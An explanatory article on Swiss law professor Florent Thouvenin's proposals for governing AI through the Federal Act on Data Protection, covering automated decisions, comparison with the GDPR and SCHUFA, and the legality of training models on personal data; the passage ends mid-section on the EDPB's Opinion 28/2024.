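# Florent Thouvenin on Swiss Data Protection Law as a Tool for Governing AI

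## Thouvenin and the Swiss Data Protection Act

Florent Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich, argues that Switzerland's Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP, in German DSG) already covers what AI systems do with personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. He would amend the FADP in a few places and supplement it with sector-specific rules and with duties for large online platforms. He does not want a general AI statute like the AI Act the European Union adopted in 2024.

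Switzerland is not an EU member, so neither the AI Act nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is Swiss law, though both can apply to Swiss companies that serve customers in the EU. Switzerland must therefore decide what to add to its own statutes. Thouvenin (2026), in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* ("A legal framework for AI in Switzerland"), proposes five changes. Three would amend the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) so that people can recognise when they are dealing with a machine, the duty to inform about automated decisions extends somewhat further, and the Act expressly addresses the training of AI models. The other two concern how large platforms' recommender systems work and how these platforms label inauthentic content of political or social relevance.

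Thouvenin and Volz (2024), in *Datenschutz*, argue that the Act already covers AI because Parliament drafted its rules to be technology-neutral, so that they apply to every handling of personal data, whatever the tool. They conclude that Switzerland needs no separate statute for the handling of such data by AI. The wording supports them, since Article 5 defines processing as any handling of personal data, "irrespective of the means and procedures used", and the Act does not mention artificial intelligence. Because the Act covers only personal data, it does not apply to an AI system that works only on weather readings or engine noise.

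### Thouvenin and his texts

Thouvenin is full professor of information and communications law. According to the University of Zurich's profile page, *Florent Thouvenin*, he also heads the steering committee of the university's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL) and presides over the Swiss Forum for Communications Law. Stephanie Volz, his co-author on several of the texts below, is the ITSL's managing director. Thouvenin (2026), in *Publikationsliste*, records a large body of work on copyright and trade marks as well. The texts that bear on data protection and AI are these:

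- 2018: *Datenschutz und automatisierte Entscheidungen*, on data protection and automated decisions, with Alfred Früh and Damian George.
- 2020: *Automatisierte Entscheidungen*, on the same subject from the standpoint of private law, with Früh.
- 2021: *Informational Self-Determination*, on whether a person's control over their own data is a convincing rationale for data protection law.
- June 2021: *Künstliche Intelligenz: Handlungsbedarf im Schweizer Recht*, on where Swiss law needs to act on AI, with Nadja Braun Binder and four others.
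- November 2021: *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a position paper with a large interdisciplinary group.
- 2022: *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, on how to read the EU's rule, with Früh and Simon Henseler.
- 2023: *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung*, a return to self-determination, subtitled "Intuition, Illusion, Implosion".
- June 2024: *Datenschutz*, the white paper with Volz.
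- 2024: *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, a journal article with Volz on a legal framework for the use of AI.
- 2025: *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen*, on developing AI models.
- March 2026: *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, on transparency and data protection.

### How the Act works for private parties

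The Swiss Federal Assembly passed the revised *Federal Act on Data Protection* in September 2020, and it took effect on 1 September 2023. Under Article 34, a federal body may process personal data only if it has a statutory basis. A private person, a term that includes companies, may process personal data without one, as long as it does not unlawfully breach the personality rights of the people concerned. In Swiss private law, these rights protect such things as privacy and reputation.

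These obligations fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. When a company enters customer data into ChatGPT or Gemini, Thouvenin and Volz treat the company as the controller and the provider as a processor acting on its behalf. If the provider also uses the input for its own purposes, such as developing its system further, it becomes a controller too.

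Under Article 30, a controller breaches personality rights if it violates the principles in Article 6 or the data security duty in Article 8, processes a person's data against their express wishes, or discloses sensitive data, such as health data, to third parties. In general, there is no breach if the person has made the data generally accessible and has not expressly prohibited their processing.

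The principles in Article 6 are short and broad. Processing must be lawful, proportionate and in good faith. People must be able to recognise the purpose for which a controller collects their data, and later uses must be compatible with that purpose. The controller must destroy or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires them. The controller must also check that the data are accurate, but accuracy depends on what the data are for. Thouvenin and Volz give the example of a wrong telephone number in a system that only sends newsletters, which does not breach the principle, although the person can still demand a correction. They apply the same test when a generative AI system invents facts about somebody.

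A controller that has breached a principle has not necessarily acted unlawfully. Under Article 31 consent, a statute, or an overriding private or public interest can justify the breach. Consent counts only if the person gives it voluntarily and with adequate information, and it must be explicit for sensitive data and for high-risk profiling (linking data so that someone can assess essential aspects of a personality). For overriding interests the Swiss Federal Assembly wrote a list of examples into Article 31(2):

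- data about a contracting party, in direct connection with the contract
- data about a business competitor
- checks of a person's creditworthiness
- journalism in periodical media
- purposes not related to specific persons, in particular research, planning or statistics
- data about the public activities of public figures

Several of these examples have further conditions. Even when a case fits an example, the controller only "may" have an overriding interest, so someone still has to weigh the interests on both sides. The words "in particular" leave the list open, and Thouvenin reads them to mean that a controller whose case fits none of the examples can still rely on an overriding interest. His argument about training AI models starts from the example on purposes not related to specific persons. Thouvenin and Volz report a widespread view, however, that no interest can justify a breach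 of data security.

Consumer credit illustrates this sequence. A lender obtains records of how an applicant has paid past bills. Shops and telephone companies collected those records to run their own accounts, so the lender's use may well breach purpose limitation. Article 31 still offers a justification if the lender uses no sensitive data and no high-risk profiling, the data are no more than ten years old, the applicant is an adult, and any third party that receives the data needs them for a contract with the applicant. The same conditions apply whether a clerk or a neural network reads the records, but the choice can matter in practice because a system that combines enough data to assess essential aspects of the applicant's personality is carrying out high-risk profiling, which rules out this particular justification.

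The GDPR reverses this order by requiring a legal basis for every act of processing from the outset, such as consent, a contract, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Processing without a basis is unlawful, even if it is harmless. A Swiss company that follows the principles needs no such basis. For many everyday uses, the two laws probably lead to the same result, because weighing legitimate interests under the GDPR is much like weighing overriding interests under Article 31 of the Swiss Act.

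The two laws differ when a controller has breached a principle. The GDPR requires a legal basis in addition to compliance with the principles, and having one does not excuse a breach, whereas a Swiss controller can breach purpose limitation and still act lawfully if its interest is weighty enough. This flexibility matters to AI developers because they often reuse data that somebody else collected for another purpose. It also partly explains why Thouvenin can ask for so few amendments.

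### Duties to inform and the right of access

A law that lets controllers start processing data without a legal basis relies heavily on the people affected to object, and they can object only to processing they know about. Thouvenin calls transparency probably the most important principle of data protection law. He thinks the existing duties to inform and the right of access already provide most of the transparency needed when AI involves personal data.

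Article 19 contains the general duty to inform. A controller that collects personal data must tell the person concerned its identity, why it wants the data and, where relevant, who will receive the data. If the data go abroad, it must name the country. The duty also applies when the data come from somebody else, but then the controller must also state, within a month, which categories of data it processes.

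Article 20 makes several exceptions to the duty to inform. The duty lapses if the person already has the information, if a law requires the processing, or if the controller has a statutory duty of confidentiality. When the data come from a source other than the person, it also lapses if informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A private controller may also withhold information because of its own overriding interests, provided it does not intend to pass the data to third parties.

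Article 21 also requires controllers to inform people about automated individual decisions, which are based exclusively on automated processing and have either a legal consequence for the person or a considerable adverse effect on them. The controller must let the person state their point of view on request, and the person can demand that a human review the result. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), who supervises compliance with the Act, mentions profiling, taxation, healthcare services and credit ratings in *Duty to provide information* as areas where such decisions may occur. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty should also cover decisions in which a human plays some part.

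Under Article 21(3) neither the duty to inform nor the right to a review applies in two situations:

- The decision is directly connected with concluding or performing a contract between the controller and the person, and the controller grants the person's request.
- The person has explicitly consented to an automated decision.

A lender therefore has to inform the applicant of an automated decision when its software rejects a loan application, but not when it approves one. The FDPIC gives a contract concluded "on the desired terms" as an example of a granted request. This suggests that a request would not count as granted if the automated offer carried a higher interest rate than the applicant asked for, although the Act does not settle the point.

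Article 21(4) also requires federal bodies to label automated individual decisions as such. They need not let the person state their views or request a human review where the law gives that person no right to a hearing before the decision. The Act does not require private controllers to label such decisions. As far as Thouvenin can see, most of them put a general notice in their privacy policy and do not inform people case by case, which he considers permissible.

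The right of access in Article 25 lets anyone ask a controller whether it processes data about them, and nobody can waive this right in advance. The answer is generally free and due within 30 days. It must include the data, the purpose of the processing, how long the controller will keep the data and, if known, where they came from. Under Article 25(2)(f), it must also state whether the controller has taken an automated individual decision and, if so, the "logic" behind it.

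The Act does not define that logic. Thouvenin and Volz believe that users of AI systems can meet the requirement, though they concede that making such systems explainable is a challenge. Article 26 lets a controller refuse or restrict access, for instance to protect overriding interests of third parties, but the controller must give its reasons.

### Enforcement and fines

A person whose rights a private controller has breached can ask a civil court to prohibit the processing or order the data deleted. The FDPIC can investigate, order a controller to change or stop its processing, and order it to provide the information that Articles 19, 21 and 25 require. The Act does not let the FDPIC impose fines. Fines fall under criminal law, and the cantons prosecute the offences.

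Under Article 60, a private person can be fined up to 250,000 francs, on complaint, for wilfully failing to provide the information due under Article 19 or Article 21(1), or for wilfully giving false or incomplete information under Articles 19, 21 or 25 to 27. The list has gaps that matter for AI. Breaching the Article 6 principles is not in itself punishable by a fine, and a controller that correctly announces its automated decision but then refuses the human review does not commit an offence under Article 60. Article 63 would apply only if the controller wilfully disobeyed an FDPIC order that threatened the penalty.

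Fines also normally fall on the individuals responsible rather than on the company. The authority may fine the business instead only if the fine would not exceed 50,000 francs and finding the individual would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR, by contrast, lets supervisory authorities fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Federal Council's decision of February 2025

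The Federal Council, the Swiss government, had to consider whether to rely mainly on this Act to govern AI, and in November 2023 it commissioned an overview of regulatory options. On 12 February 2025, it announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention, a 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and amend Swiss law where the treaty requires it. Work on rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport, would continue.

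According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), the amendments should be sector-specific as far as possible. General rules across sectors should be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government also wants non-binding measures such as industry solutions. Its stated aims are to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and increase public trust in AI. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. The Swiss Federal Council had announced the signing the day before in *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

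Thouvenin thinks the Federal Council was right not to regulate AI as a technology the way the EU has. The Council's decision also leaves room for the amendments he proposes, since data protection is one of the few fields where it accepts general rules. The Council first promised a consultation draft by the end of 2026, but OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October update, puts the consultation in spring 2027.

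## Automated decisions: prohibition, right to refuse or duty to inform

In the late 1970s France passed a law that in principle banned automated decisions about people. The EU put a similar rule into its 1995 data protection directive at France's insistence, and Article 22 of the GDPR later adopted it. Thouvenin and Früh (2020), in *Automatisierte Entscheidungen*, complain that nobody seriously analysed the risks of such decisions at any stage.

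Switzerland chose a weaker instrument. Article 21 of the revised Act now contains a duty to inform, together with the rights to a hearing and a human review. The Federal Council first proposed such a duty in 2003, but Parliament dropped it, as Braun Binder (2020) recounts in *Automatisierte Entscheidungen*, an article on public authorities in the same journal issue.

### Article 22 GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

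Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or only a right to refuse. If it is a prohibition, a lender whose software rejects applications breaks the law from the first rejection unless an exception applies, whereas a right to refuse would let the lender continue until an applicant objects. The consent exception supports the first reading, since it hardly makes sense unless such decisions are otherwise forbidden. The wording and the article's place in the chapter on individual rights support the second. Thouvenin and Früh leaned towards the second reading, partly because the GDPR also obliges controllers to tell people about automated decisions, and that information is most useful to someone who can still refuse. Two years earlier, writing with Damian George, they had read the article as a prohibition. In its later SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU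 Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

For a rejected loan applicant, the GDPR and Swiss law differ less than these labels suggest. The GDPR permits the automated rejection if the contract exception applies, and the applicant can demand human intervention. Swiss law permits the rejection without requiring an exception, and the applicant can demand a human review. The laws differ more when the applicant has explicitly consented to an automated decision. In Switzerland, this consent removes both the duty to inform and the right to a review, but under the GDPR the applicant keeps the right to human intervention.

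### The case for the stricter rule

The most fundamental argument for a prohibition is that when a machine decides about a person, it reduces them to an object and violates their dignity and autonomy. Thouvenin and Früh reply that machines still follow human planning and rules, and that nobody may treat people as objects, with or without a machine. A clerk who applies a rule book to a pile of files without thinking about the applicants treats them no better. This reply shows that the wrong does not depend on a machine, but it does not quite show that machine decisions are harmless. A defender of the prohibition could answer that a clerk can at least notice an unusual case.

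A second argument concerns quality. Since the 1960s, critics had assumed that machines could not differentiate well between cases. When the European Commission proposed its directive in 1992, it warned that human decision-makers may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective and incontestable. Thouvenin and Früh consider this out of date. They argue that a system with enough good data can differentiate very finely, while irrelevant factors often sway people. They cite a well-known but since disputed study in which judges ruled on prisoners' requests much more strictly before lunch than after. They also note that machines have classified traffic signs and breast cancer images more accurately than people.

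Those image tasks have a right answer that someone can check. Lending is harder to judge, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. The evidence therefore supports the claim that machines can beat people at some tasks, but it is weaker support for the claim that a particular credit model does.

They do not think opacity justifies a stricter rule either. They argue that people have prejudices too and often give reasons for a decision that differ from their actual ones, whereas one can at least in theory trace how a machine reached its result. Thouvenin is more cautious about this in 2026, writing that even the developers and users of AI systems often do not know exactly how a system gets from input to output.

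Their reply is weakest on fairness. They accept that a system may discriminate by relying on race, age or sex, or on characteristics that correlate with them. It might also be unfair to refuse credit because of a postcode, even if people there do default more often. They conclude that the risk of unfair decisions is not much higher with machines than with people, but their discussion mainly shows how hard fairness is to define.

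Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2024) is less confident. In its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*, it expects AI to aggravate and accelerate existing discrimination and give it a collective dimension, although it also thinks that a well-designed system can expose unequal treatment. It mentions the Dutch family benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a system with racial profiling criteria and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A biased system can harm many more people than a prejudiced clerk, who handles only some of the files. This is a good reason to test systems for bias, but it does not obviously support a prohibition that no longer applies once a human signs the decision.

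### What Thouvenin and Früh would keep

According to Thouvenin and Früh, a prohibition would be justified only if machine decisions were generally worse than human ones or far more likely to be unfair. Once they have rejected the dignity argument, they see no good reason for a right to refuse either. They do accept three more modest aims, and each supports one element of the Swiss rule:

- People should know that a machine has decided about them, which calls for a duty to inform.
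- They should be able to understand how the decision came about, because most people accept only decisions they can follow and because nobody can effectively challenge a decision without knowing its basis. The right to learn the "logic" under Article 25 serves this aim.
- They should be able to give feedback. A system that never learns of special cases and mistakes perpetuates the conditions that existed when the company introduced it. The right to state one's view provides this feedback.

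They consider the right to human review unnecessary because they think it rests on the mistaken belief that human decisions are superior. Its only merit might be political, since it could reassure sceptics that a human still decides in an emergency.

Without the review, though, the hearing loses much of its value to the person concerned. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant because it has confused her with somebody of the same name, and she writes to the bank to explain the mistake. Her letter may then improve the system for later applicants, but nobody has to reconsider her application. Thouvenin and Früh do not say how the hearing would change an individual decision.

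### The word "solely"

Article 21 applies only to a decision based exclusively on automated processing, and Article 22 GDPR has the same limit. Thouvenin and Früh criticise it sharply. Even minimal human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, although a machine may have settled everything that matters. The affected person has the same difficulty in understanding the result and responding to it when software prepares the decision and a human merely adopts it. (They also object that the rule leaves out decisions made without personal data.)

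They doubted that a better line existed on the scale from purely human to purely automated decisions, and it seemed impossible to them to define even roughly how much automation calls for regulation. They added that it usually makes no difference to the person affected whether an employee or a machine applies a fixed set of rules, because what matters is the content of the rules and their consequences.

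They therefore tentatively suggested a different criterion, under which the law would cover decisions based on correlations but not those based on causal reasoning. Older expert systems used if-then rules that imitate human reasoning from causes, whereas machine learning usually relies on correlations. For example, a bank's data may show that residents of a certain area default more often, and the bank may then refuse them credit without knowing why they default.

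They were concerned that people may be unable to recognise the correlations or see why they matter. Accuracy was not their reason, since they say that correlations produce no more errors than causal rules. But the criterion is a poor fit for the concern about understanding. Anyone can understand a rule about postcodes, although it rests on a correlation, and human credit officers also rely on correlations. Thouvenin does not return to the idea in 2026.

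### Extending the duty to partly automated decisions

Thouvenin reports that Article 21 has had hardly any practical effect so far, because few companies let machines alone make decisions with serious consequences. Most use AI to support human decisions, and then neither the special duty to inform nor the right to learn the logic behind a decision applies. Several proposals would close this gap.

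In June 2023 members of parliament submitted initiative 23.438. Thouvenin lists it under the name Wasserfallen, while datenrecht.ch (2023), a Swiss website on data law, attributes it to the Green group. The sponsors argued that a partly automated decision can have consequences as serious as a fully automated one. Their draft copies Article 21 almost word for word but applies to decisions that rest "to a large extent" on artificial intelligence. The Bundesamt für Justiz notes that the present rule does not cover even a very substantial decision aid, and says that extending the duty to inform to partly automated decisions could be an advantage.

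Braun Binder goes further for public authorities. She wants them to list their decision support systems in a register and to inform everyone affected by a decision that relies on such a system. One of her examples is COMPAS, software that some US states use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It assigns offenders to groups by certain criteria, but outsiders cannot tell why someone was put in a particular group. Because COMPAS only supports a human decision, a rule for fully automated decisions would not cover it. Her argument does not apply directly to a bank, because private companies, unlike authorities, generally don't have to hear people or give reasons for their decisions.

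Thouvenin starts his 2026 reply from this difference. He asks why a bank must disclose that a machine refused an application when it need not explain a refusal by a human. He can explain the duty only by an old and still common scepticism about the quality of automated decisions, and he finds no substantive justification for the duty in the Federal Council's explanatory report or the parliamentary debates. He argues that one should find out what purpose the duty serves, and whether it achieves that purpose, before extending it to all partly automated decisions.

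His second objection is that the duty would be too broad. On the usual reading, a decision is not exclusively automated if a human plays any part in the substantive assessment. If "partly automated" correspondingly covers every decision in which a machine plays any part, the duty would apply to a great many company decisions that people essentially make themselves. This is a valid objection to a duty for all partly automated decisions, but it hardly applies to initiative 23.438, whose wording already requires that the decision rest largely on AI.

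Even so, Thouvenin accepts that the present rule is too narrow because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgment would point to an error. He relies on work by Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich about public administration and on a literature review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort and to treat the system's suggestion as reliable. They do so especially under stress or time pressure, and even more if they would have to justify departing from it. Thouvenin gives no figures, so it is unclear how often a loan officer would follow a wrong score.

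The European Commission described much the same danger in 1992, and Thouvenin and Früh dismissed it as outdated in 2020. It was always an odd reason for a rule about decisions made without humans, because the danger arises only when a human gives a machine's result too much weight.

Thouvenin proposes replacing "exclusively" in Article 21 with "essentially" (*im Wesentlichen*). The duty to inform and the right to learn the logic behind the decision would then also apply where a human takes part but contributes nothing relevant, for instance by merely checking and signing off the machine's decision.

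### One loan refusal in three versions

Suppose somebody asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's software calculates a low score and recommends refusing it. In the first version, the software sends the refusal itself. In the second, a clerk signs the refusal without opening the file. In the third, the clerk considers the score along with the applicant's payslips, existing debts and history with the bank, and then refuses.

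| Who refuses the loan? | Present Article 21 | "Essentially" automated | All partly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk who signs unexamined | Disputable | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk who weighs the score among other factors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The widest rule would be a little strange in the third version, because it would let the applicant demand human review of a decision a human had already made. The applicant might still want to know how much the score counted. Under Thouvenin's proposal, the applicant could use the general right of access to see the bank's data about them, but not the logic of the score.

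Article 21 may already cover the second version, although Thouvenin assumes that it does not. The Federal Council, as Braun Binder quotes it, calls a decision automated if no natural person has carried out a substantive assessment and decided on that basis. A clerk who never opened the file has made no such assessment. On this definition, Thouvenin's amendment would partly confirm existing law. It would add more where the clerk takes a quick look, finds nothing odd and agrees.

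Initiative 23.438 would probably treat the first two versions as Thouvenin does, provided the software counts as AI, which a simple points table might not. According to datenrecht.ch, the initiative's sponsors would look to the EU's AI Act for a definition of AI. Thouvenin's wording avoids this problem because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice dealt with a company that calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. The company could argue that it made no decision, and the lender could argue that a human made it. The Court held that the scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender relies decisively on the score in deciding on the loan. The Bundesamt für Justiz considers this a broader understanding of automated decisions than the Swiss one. It recommends monitoring the judgment's effects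 in Switzerland while taking into account the particularities of Swiss law.

Under both SCHUFA and Thouvenin's proposal, the test is what actually determined the result, even if a human signed the decision. But the Court applies Article 22 to the scoring company, which knows how it calculated the score, while Thouvenin's amendment would apply to whoever takes the essentially automated decision, normally the bank. A bank that buys scores would have to explain a logic it may not know, and a Swiss court would still have to decide whether the scoring company has duties of its own.

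The judgment also reaches slightly further than Thouvenin's test in the third version of the loan refusal. If a clerk reads the payslips but still lets the score tip the balance, it is open to argument whether the bank has drawn decisively on the score. Under Thouvenin's test, the clerk has probably made a relevant contribution.

### Can anyone apply "essentially"?

The present wording is already difficult. Suter's dissertation *Automatisierte Einzelentscheidungen im (Schweizer) Datenschutzrecht* (2024), which Thouvenin supervised, devotes about sixty pages to the elements of an exclusively automated decision before setting out a test scheme. The word "essentially" adds a question of degree that Thouvenin and Früh themselves thought unanswerable in 2020.

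A court could probably identify an automated decision by asking whether the clerk had information beyond the score, had the authority and time to depart from it, and ever did so. If a clerk approves three hundred recommendations a day and has never rejected one, the decisions are essentially automated. But the bank holds all this evidence, and the applicant sees only a signed letter. The bank would also have to classify its own procedures first, and it has some incentive to say that its clerks exercise judgment.

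Automation bias makes the line harder to draw. A conscientious clerk who reads the whole file may still give the score too much weight without anyone noticing. If this bias is the reason for extending the duty to inform, it is also a reason to include some cases that look like genuine human decisions, but Thouvenin's proposal leaves those out. He accepts that gap so that the duty doesn't cover the many decisions that raise no problem.

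Vagueness is also a problem for the people who must apply the rule, since wilfully failing to inform under Article 21(1) can lead to a fine. Thouvenin makes a similar point against a general duty to label AI-generated content, arguing that nobody could say how much human work is enough and that providers would not know when the duty begins. The same difficulty arises here, though examples in an ordinance or guidance from the FDPIC could reduce it. "Essentially" still seems preferable to "exclusively", which encourages companies to avoid the rule by adding a human signature, and to "partly", which would cover almost everything.

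### Who reads the notice?

In 2020 Thouvenin and Früh paid close attention to when a company should inform people about an automated decision, because the draft Swiss rule did not say whether it had to do so before or after the decision. They thought the wording suggested afterwards, which was enough for a hearing and a review, but they saw good reasons to inform people beforehand. A loan applicant, for example, could then go to another lender. Ideally, people would be informed shortly before the decision, which for a loan would mean during the application process. They rejected the GDPR's approach of informing people when the controller collects the data, because years may pass before the decision, which makes the information practically worthless.

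By 2026 Thouvenin has become much more relaxed. He considers general notices in companies' privacy policies both permissible and sensible if few people care how a decision was made. Those who do care can look up whether a company makes automated decisions and then ask about their own case.

He admits that most people do not read privacy policies. One study he cites is a 2016 eye-tracking experiment by Nili Steinfeld. Her participants read a policy fairly carefully when it appeared on the screen by default, but most skipped it when they could agree without opening it. That result fits the 2020 advice better than the 2026 advice, since it suggests that a notice within the loan application would reach people who don't open a link to a policy.

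Thouvenin concedes that he cannot say whether people notice this information, ask for it or find it useful, because there are no empirical surveys. His acceptance of general notices therefore rests on an assumption about demand. Low demand would also be hard to interpret at present, because people can hardly ask about decisions they do not know are automated. A lender could test whether people are uninterested or unaware by showing one group of applicants a short notice before they apply, giving another group only the privacy policy, and counting how many in each group ask for the logic behind the decision or a review of it.

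He also no longer proposes to drop human review, but would grant both the review and the hearing only to people who have first used their right of access. A rejected loan applicant would have to suspect that a machine was involved, send an access request and wait up to 30 days for the answer before asking for a review. This would spare companies many routine reviews, and applicants would at least know the logic behind the decision before contesting it. But the review may come too late for someone who needs the loan that month.

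## Training AI models on personal data

Developers train software that scores loan applicants on the records of earlier bank customers. Large language models use data about far more people, because their developers collect text from all over the web. Thouvenin (2025) concludes in *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen* that training usually breaches one or more principles of the Federal Act on Data Protection, but that the developer's interests nearly always justify the breach.

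Thouvenin uses "training" to cover three steps. The model first learns correlations from the data. The developer then validates it, mainly to check that it has not fitted those data too closely, and finally tests it on new data.

### Which principles training breaches

Training usually breaches the principle that people must be able to recognise when someone collects and processes their data. Developers rarely get data from the people concerned. They buy large datasets or crawl websites, so someone whose forum post ends up in a dataset normally has no way of knowing.

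Whether training also breaches purpose limitation depends on the model. A new use is incompatible with the original purpose if it is unexpected or inappropriate. Thouvenin and Volz argued in 2024, and Thouvenin repeated in 2025, that a developer can use X-rays of broken bones to train a fracture detector without breaching the principle, but not social media photos to train facial recognition software, because the software serves a completely different purpose from the photos. Thouvenin treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the same way as facial recognition software, since people can use them for anything.

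The exception in Article 30 for data that people have made generally accessible could cover a portrait that someone posted on their own public social media profile, but it is unlikely to cover a picture that a friend uploaded.

Thouvenin is more lenient about data minimisation, which allows a controller to use only the data its purpose requires. He argues that a very large dataset can be necessary because more data generally make a better model. He takes a similar view of storage limitation, since developers often keep the training data in separate databases to retrain or test the model later, comply with a technical standard or have evidence for a lawsuit. On this reading, the two principles hardly limit the amount of data, but they can still limit its content, for example by keeping patients' names out of the many X-rays needed to train a fracture detector.

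### Purposes not related to specific persons

A developer that has breached a principle needs a justification under Article 31, and usually the only one available is an overriding interest. The developer can hardly ask for consent from the millions of people whose posts it has crawled. Statutes sometimes require companies to keep records, but they almost never provide a basis for the training itself.

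Thouvenin relies on the statutory example in Article 31(2)(e), which covers purposes not related to specific persons, "in particular" research, planning and statistics. He argues that training is such a purpose because the developer only wants a model that performs its task well, and does not want to learn anything about the people in the data or draw any consequences for them.

This argument also covers facial recognition. The software learns from the photos how to compare faces in general, and its operator needs a separate picture of a person to recognise them. Training can therefore be lawful in both of Thouvenin's cases. The X-ray developer also needs the justification if patients could not recognise that it was using their images, even though it has respected purpose limitation. The argument would probably fail for a model meant to imitate a particular person's voice, because the developer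 then wants data about that person specifically.

The statutory example has three conditions:

- The controller must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose permits. If that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, it must take appropriate measures to prevent anyone from identifying the people concerned.
- It may disclose sensitive data to third parties only in a form that does not identify anyone. If that is impossible, it must ensure that the third parties process the data only for purposes not related to specific persons.
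- It may publish the results only in a form that does not identify anyone.

Thouvenin expects developers to meet the first condition through technical measures, though he does not say which. This fits poorly with his later remark that a developer can answer access requests because it keeps the training data in a database, since a developer that can find a person's data there has not anonymised it. He could reply that retraining and testing still require the original data, but a developer that keeps improving its model might then never have to anonymise the data.

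The second condition matters for the X-rays because health data are sensitive. Before giving the X-rays to a software company, a hospital would have to remove everything that identifies the patients. If it could not, it would have to make sure, for instance by contract, that the company used the X-rays only for training.

The third condition suits a statistical study but not an AI model. Thouvenin cites two Swiss lawyers, Rolf H. Weber and David Rosenthal, for the view that using a model can amount to publishing its training data. He disagrees, even where the model itself is public, because somebody would first have to extract the data by technical means. But he adds that the providers and operators must have protected the model so well that nobody would ordinarily go to the trouble of extracting the data.

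If a developer does not meet all three conditions, Thouvenin relies instead on a direct weighing of interests under Article 31(1), since the statutory list of examples is not exhaustive. He thinks the developer will almost always have an overriding interest, because training normally has no consequences for the people whose data it uses. This fallback makes the three conditions much less important, and his argument then depends largely on his claim about consequences.

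### What a trained model contains

Thouvenin and Volz wrote in 2024 that a trained system does not store personal data "as such". A generative system produces the data anew in response to a prompt rather than retrieving a stored entry, as a database does. They also described inversion attacks, in which an attacker trains a model and compares it with the target model to draw conclusions about the target's training data.

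Because both methods can reveal personal data, Thouvenin and Volz argue that a provider discloses personal data by putting its system on the market if the system is inadequately protected. It does not if it has secured the system well and the risk of extraction is low. Such disclosure usually breaches the principle of transparency and often that of purpose limitation, though an overriding interest can probably justify these breaches. It also breaches the data security duty in Article 8, which on the widespread view no interest can justify, so a developer can justify training on personal data more easily than leaving that data open to extraction.

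In the 2025 article, Thouvenin now accepts that models regularly memorise sequences from their training data, and that in many cases people can extract at least some personal data with a certain effort. But he adds a new argument that such models do not always contain personal data in the legal sense. It depends on whether the company handling the model has an interest in identifying people and can do so with reasonable effort. A shop that uses a language model to answer customers' questions normally has neither the interest nor the ability.

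This is more realistic than the 2024 account, but it is unclear how the new test fits with the old exception for poorly protected models. A stalker who uses a model may have a strong interest in someone's home address even if the provider has none. If the model contains no personal data from the provider's point of view, the provider could argue that it has nothing to secure.

### What people can demand

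Developers that obtain data from third parties can usually rely on an exception to the duty to inform the people concerned, because informing them would take disproportionate effort. Thouvenin would then require only a general notice to the public, for example on the developer's website. People can also ask the developer whether it has used their data for training, but they usually cannot ask a company that only operates the model, such as a shop.

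In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz thought that people could demand correction or deletion of training data, or object to their use, if the requirements of the particular right were met. They excluded these rights for the finished model unless it was poorly protected. The 2025 article explains why people will rarely succeed even before the model is finished:

- **Correction:** Because accuracy depends on the purpose, a single wrong birth date hardly ever matters for training. Thouvenin also rejects a claim to correct the finished model, because changing individual data in it is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The Act contains no such exception for corrections, so he borrows it from other provisions, including the duty to inform, or relies on the ban on abusing a right.
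- **Deletion:** This requires an unlawful breach, and he thinks that developers can almost always justify theirs.
- **Objection:** If someone objects before training, the developer needs a weightier interest, but it can still prevail. If they object afterwards, he would generally let the developer prevail because it cannot remove the data with reasonable effort.

People who want to keep their data out of a model therefore have to object early, but their only warning may be a notice on a website they never visit. Thouvenin's argument about disproportionate effort also leaves out an easier remedy, since a provider that cannot remove an address from a model can often still block answers that contain it.

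### Does training really have no consequences?

The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's supervisory authorities cooperate, set a stricter test in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The authorities must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

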